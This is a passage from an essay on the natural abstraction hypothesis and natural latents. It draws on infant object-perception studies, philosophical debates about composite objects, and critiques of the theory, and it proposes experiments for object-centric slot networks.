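The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately satisfies both mediation and redundancy. A thermometer gives the same reading at either end of the container, and once the temperature is known, the molecules at one end provide no further information about those at the other. A list of every molecule's state would satisfy mediation but not redundancy, because nobody could reconstruct the list from one end. An empty summary would satisfy redundancy but fail mediation, because it would not account for the matching temperatures.

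Suppose one learner uses a natural latent $\Lambda$, and another makes the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$ with a different latent $\Lambda'$ that satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that $\Lambda$ is then a function of $\Lambda'$. Each of the two parts determines $\Lambda$, so the information they share includes $\Lambda$, and $\Lambda'$ must contain all of that shared information. The second latent may also contain much more, but if both latents are natural, each can be calculated from the other.

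The theorem also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell consider 1,000 flips of a coin with an unknown bias, followed by another 1,000. The second batch nearly always shows whether heads or tails was more common in the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. The theorem then guarantees that the bias determines the more common side to within about 0.12 bits. With only three flips, no natural latent exists, because a single flip gives too little information about the bias.

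Wentworth's essay *Natural Latents: The Concepts* (2024) applies the two conditions to a wooden chair. Anyone who knows the chair's geometry can work out its position and orientation from any one part. Given that position and orientation, the small vibrations of different parts are roughly independent. The geometry is also a natural latent, but over time, because it can be measured at any moment and, once it is known, the chair's arrangement at one time gives no further information about its arrangement much later. In this account, the chair is a single object because it has these two natural latents.

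### A plain ball and a patchwork ball

Two imaginary balls illustrate what this means for networks that learn from images. The first ball has a single colour, chosen for each image from eight equally likely colours. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two patches on the ball, each with its own camera noise. Either patch reveals the colour, and the patches are independent given the colour. The colour is therefore a natural latent, and the patches share 3 bits of information. Wentworth and Lorell use a similar example, in which any small patch of a picture of a bike reveals the bike's colour.

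The second ball is covered in patches, each with a colour chosen independently of the others and chosen again for each image. One patch's colour therefore gives no information about another's, so the only natural latent is the empty summary. But if a video shows the ball sliding, without turning, in one of eight equally likely directions, each patch's movement reveals the direction. The patches are independent given that direction, so the direction is a natural latent.

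| Ball | Shared by two patches in a still image | Shared by two patches in a video |
|---|---|---|
| Single colour | Colour (3 bits) | Colour and direction (6 bits) |
| Patchwork | Nothing | Direction (3 bits) |

In still images of the plain ball, the variable the patches share is colour. A model that groups pixels by colour and a model that represents objects would find the same patches and the same latent, so we can't tell the two apart by their success on the pixels. CLEVR's solids are close to this case. Real objects often fall between the plain ball and the patchwork ball. Any large patch of a striped beach ball shows its set of colours, and even on the patchwork ball, the shading in a still image gives some idea of where the centre is.

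The illustration starts with two patches already known to be on the ball, but finding such patches is difficult. A network receives pixels at fixed positions, and the same position may show the ball in one image and the floor in the next. The network therefore has to find the ball's patches before it can find what they share. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem doesn't address this problem, because it assumes that both learners divide their observations into the same parts.

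### What infants treat as one object

Infants provide evidence about grouping from before people know many kinds of object. In *Initial knowledge* (Spelke, 1994), Elizabeth Spelke describes three principles that guide young infants' reasoning about objects:

- Cohesion: a moving object stays connected and keeps its boundaries.
- Continuity: an object follows a single connected path through space and time, so it can't vanish and reappear elsewhere or pass through another object.
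- Contact: objects affect each other's motion if and only if they touch.

An earlier list, in *Principles of Object Perception* (Spelke, 1990), also included rigidity, the property that makes the twelve-number summary possible.

*Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy* (Kellman and Spelke, 1983) tested whether infants use motion to join the visible parts of an object. In the first experiment, 16 infants of about four months watched a black rod slide from side to side behind a block that hid its middle. The researchers repeated the display until the infants' looking time had halved. They then removed the block and alternately showed a complete rod and two pieces with a gap where the block had been. Infants usually look longer at something new, so if they had perceived a single rod, they should look longer at the two pieces.

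The infants looked much longer at the two pieces but showed no renewed interest in the complete rod. Another 16 infants, who had first watched a display in which only the top of the rod moved, looked at the complete rod and the two pieces about equally. In a later experiment, the visible ends stayed still, and the infants did not perceive a connected object even though the ends had the same colour and lined up.

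Touch gives a similar result. In *Effects of Motion and Figural Goodness on Haptic Object Perception in Infancy*, Streri and Spelke (1989) gave four-month-olds a ring to hold in each hand, out of view. When the rings moved rigidly together, the infants perceived them as one connected object, even if the rings differed in substance, weight, texture and shape. Spelke, Breinlinger and colleagues conclude in *Gestalt relations and object perception* that infants don't seem to use similarity and good form to find the boundaries between adjacent objects. Infants therefore seem to group by the information that the patches of the patchwork ball share, and not by the plain ball's single colour.

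This supports the natural-units reading, but not the idea that a learner could discover objects from data alone. Spelke argues that the principles are innate, because a child who couldn't already pick out objects couldn't learn how they behave. If so, these units are a product of evolution, which is still evidence that they are useful in the physical world. Spelke also points out that young infants don't seem to expect unsupported objects to fall, although they often see things fall. Continuity holds for every object of everyday size, whereas many objects stay up without visible support. The principles that appear first are thus the most reliable, as one would expect if they reflect the structure of the world.

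The experiments with stationary rods also suggest that, even if objects are natural units, we shouldn't expect too much of learners that see only still images. Infants did badly at finding objects without motion, and networks trained on CLEVR face a similar task.

The psychological principles and the conditions for a natural latent can lead to different groupings of a solid and its shadow. Van de Walle, Rubenstein and Spelke (1998) explain that shadows violate cohesion, because they blend when they meet and break apart when they cross from one surface to another. They also violate contact, because a shadow moves with an object that it may not touch. The psychological principles would therefore separate a solid from its shadow. But if the light stays fixed, the solid's position can be inferred from either one, so the two conditions for a natural latent give some reason to group them, as IODINE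 did.

Adults may also represent an object's movement separately from its appearance. The cognitive scientist Tomer Ullman and colleagues have proposed that people have a coarse "body" representation for predicting motion and collisions, and a detailed "shape" representation for recognising objects. Video games use a similar division, with simple invisible volumes for physics and detailed surfaces for images. Training a network to reconstruct pixels strongly encourages it to learn the shape, but does little to encourage it to learn the body.

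Language provides a more general argument that people share concepts before they share words. According to *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, there are $2^{2^{8{,}000{,}000}}$ possible rules for sorting one-megabyte images into those that contain a dog and those that don't. People nevertheless learn what "dog" means from about one to five examples, so they must already have ruled out nearly all of these rules. This suggests that people have similar concepts, but since all people have similar brains, it is weaker evidence that other kinds of learner would have them too.

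### Liquids, piles and parts

A common objection is that much of the world doesn't consist of rigid bodies. Water in a glass has no fixed orientation, and a pile of sand loses its shape when someone pushes it. Wentworth replies that different materials have different natural latents. Temperature and pressure summarize a gas near equilibrium, but if the gas freezes into a solid, the useful summary becomes the solid's position, orientation and geometry. The natural abstraction hypothesis can therefore accommodate liquids, but it doesn't imply that every region of a photograph belongs to an object, even though a slot model has to assign the water and the sand to slots.

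The two conditions don't distinguish an object from its parts. Any two patches on a mug's handle share a position and orientation, so the handle meets the conditions as well as the mug does. But as long as the mug is unbroken, the handle's position and orientation contain the same information as the mug's, so separate slots for the handle and the body would store the same six numbers twice. This redundancy is a reason to prefer the largest group of parts that share the latent, though the two conditions don't include this rule. Another way to distinguish objects from parts is to assume interaction asymmetry, which means that parts of one object interact in more complex ways than separate objects do.

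Redundancy is hard to satisfy when the parts are very small. One atom's position can't determine a block's orientation, though the positions of three atoms that aren't in a line can. Redundancy is even harder to satisfy for categories. A commenter on *Natural Latents: The Concepts* objected that no single atom of a dog shows whether it belongs to a dog or a cat, and Wentworth agreed that strict redundancy is the wrong condition for most everyday concepts. A weaker condition might require most random samples of 2% of the atoms to identify the dog. Wentworth pointed out that this doesn't work as it stands, because one can construct artificial variables in which any 2% determine a fact and any smaller sample gives no information about it.

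### Scale and purpose

Whether a summary is useful also depends on what distance counts as "far away". A gear's rotation matters to someone standing beside it, but Chan, Lang and Jenner point out that noise would wipe out information about it long before that information reached another galaxy. Up close, the twelve-number summary of a block omits vibrations that matter to someone with an ear against the wood. Objects are natural units only at distances between these extremes. That range includes most of what people and robots do, but the theory doesn't yet specify its limits.

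Concepts also vary with people's goals. In the discussion of *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, one commenter gives the example of traditional Polynesian navigators, who track a journey by the apparent movement of a third island, sometimes an imaginary one. Western anthropologists found this system very hard to understand, and the navigators had as much trouble with maps drawn from above. Wentworth replies that people may use different natural abstractions, just as islanders near the equator may have no concept of snow. The claim is that the available abstractions are distinct, so two people who both have a concept of snow don't have slightly different ones.

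This reply makes the hypothesis harder to refute. *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) describes two learners with identical goals, one with a colour camera and the other with a black-and-white one. If only the first learns the concept of blue, the difference comes from the cameras, so it would probably not count against the hypothesis. But if every disagreement can be attributed to different data or goals, no experiment could count against it. Comparing learners on information they all receive avoids this problem. For example, both cameras can show where a ball is, so the hypothesis should predict that both learners represent the ball's position.

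### Doubts about composite objects

Some philosophers doubt that ordinary composite objects are part of the world's basic structure. Peter van Inwagen argues in *Material Beings* that particles make up a further thing only when their activity constitutes a life, so there are cats but no chairs. David Lewis holds instead that any collection of things makes up a further thing, including the front half of a trout and the back half of a turkey. On either view, the fact that a chair's parts hold together gives it no special status.

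The natural abstraction hypothesis concerns which summaries help a learner predict, so it doesn't have to settle what exists. The position of half a trout doesn't help predict the position of half a turkey, so treating them as one thing doesn't reduce the information needed to describe them. The parts of a chair do share their position and orientation, whether or not van Inwagen is right that chairs don't exist.

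Chan, Lang and Jenner note that philosophers also disagree about whether artifacts such as cars can be natural kinds, meaning categories that reflect real structure rather than human convention. Under the hypothesis, artifacts can be natural abstractions. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* points out that people could blur the line between minivans and pickup trucks by building vehicles halfway between them, but not by viewing the existing vehicles differently. Chairs are a harder category, because rocking chairs, stools and aeroplane seats may have little in common except that a person can sit on them. A slot can represent one particular chair whether or not chairs in general form a natural category.

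### The critique by Chan, Lang and Jenner

Chan, Lang and Jenner agree that the universe has good short summaries, but argue that the theorems don't prove the most important claims. When they wrote in 2023, no theorem showed that the summaries must be short, that they form a distinct set, or that different learners will find them. Wentworth had described the first claim as basically proven, but later accepted that this was too strong.

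The definitions also depend on the choice of variables. Suppose two particles' positions each follow a bell curve with a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The positions share about 0.74 bits of information. But physicists also describe such particles by their centre of mass and the distance from one to the other, and these two quantities are independent, so they share no information.

Wentworth responds that physical influences are local, so it is natural to divide the world into neighbouring regions and unnatural to mix the states of distant ones. Chan, Lang and Jenner are not convinced, because the centre of mass of many particles is a reasonable variable that mixes distant regions. Locality helps with images, since patches are an obvious way to divide them, but objects still move from patch to patch.

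Another gap is that the theory measures information but not how easy it is to use. An encrypted message contains all the information in the original but is little use without the key. Similarly, two networks could contain the same information about an object in forms that are hard to translate into each other. This matters for slots because a network without them may contain all the information needed to separate two cups, but not in a form that makes them easy to separate.

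Another criticism was that the earlier results held only at infinite distances. Wentworth and Lorell's later theorems address this by giving bounds for approximate cases, but they still assume an agreed division into parts and do not cover how hard it is to calculate one latent from another.

Chan, Lang and Jenner also worried about the lack of experiments, since Wentworth had called the hypothesis mainly an empirical claim. They described the evidence from other research as mixed. Image networks often develop similar internal circuits, but some features appear in only one network, and networks with the same architecture and training data can learn different solutions to the same task. Wentworth answered that small experiments had been useful, but that it was still unclear exactly what a larger one should measure.

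### What each reading predicts

The two readings of the success on rendered scenes make different predictions about what happens when one thing changes at a time:

| Change | If objects are natural units | If the scenes and architecture make objects easy to find |
|---|---|---|
| Different architectures and training tasks | The networks encode the same objects | The groupings vary with the architecture and task |
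| Different renderer or decoder, same objects | The groupings stay the same | The groupings change with the textures or the decoder |
| Colour disagrees with physical cohesion | The groupings follow cohesion | The groupings follow colour |

Networks can agree on objects without producing identical masks. Under Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, another learner may store more than the natural latent, so the appropriate test is whether one can recover each object's position and other shared properties from every network. The probes of DINOv2, CLIP and masked autoencoders are tests of this kind, though all three networks learned from photographs that people took.

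If objects are natural units, groupings should remain stable, but only across decoders that can draw every object and renderers that leave enough information to locate each one. A decoder that can't draw a sofa will divide it even if sofas are natural units, and no learner can find an object that the renderer has made invisible. The decoder comparisons in GENESIS and DINOSAUR test stability across decoders, while ClevrTex and the edited photographs in Yang and Yang test it across renderers.

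Testing the third prediction requires scenes in which colour and cohesion vary independently. A simulator could generate videos of pairs of touching blocks, with half of the pairs glued together and the colours assigned without regard to the glue. A model that had learned to find objects should use one slot for a glued pair and two for an unglued pair, whatever the colours. The videos would have to show something pushing the blocks, and the test would be more convincing if the model learned from ordinary video frames rather than with optical flow as its training target.

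Success on these tests, like success on CLEVR, wouldn't show that the world itself divides into objects. To test that claim, Wentworth proposed simulating a realistic system at a low level and measuring what information about one part of it is still available far away. If someone simulated a block as many bonded particles, without marking it as an object in the program, the hypothesis predicts that the block's position, orientation and rates of motion would account for most of what could be learned about it from distant particles.
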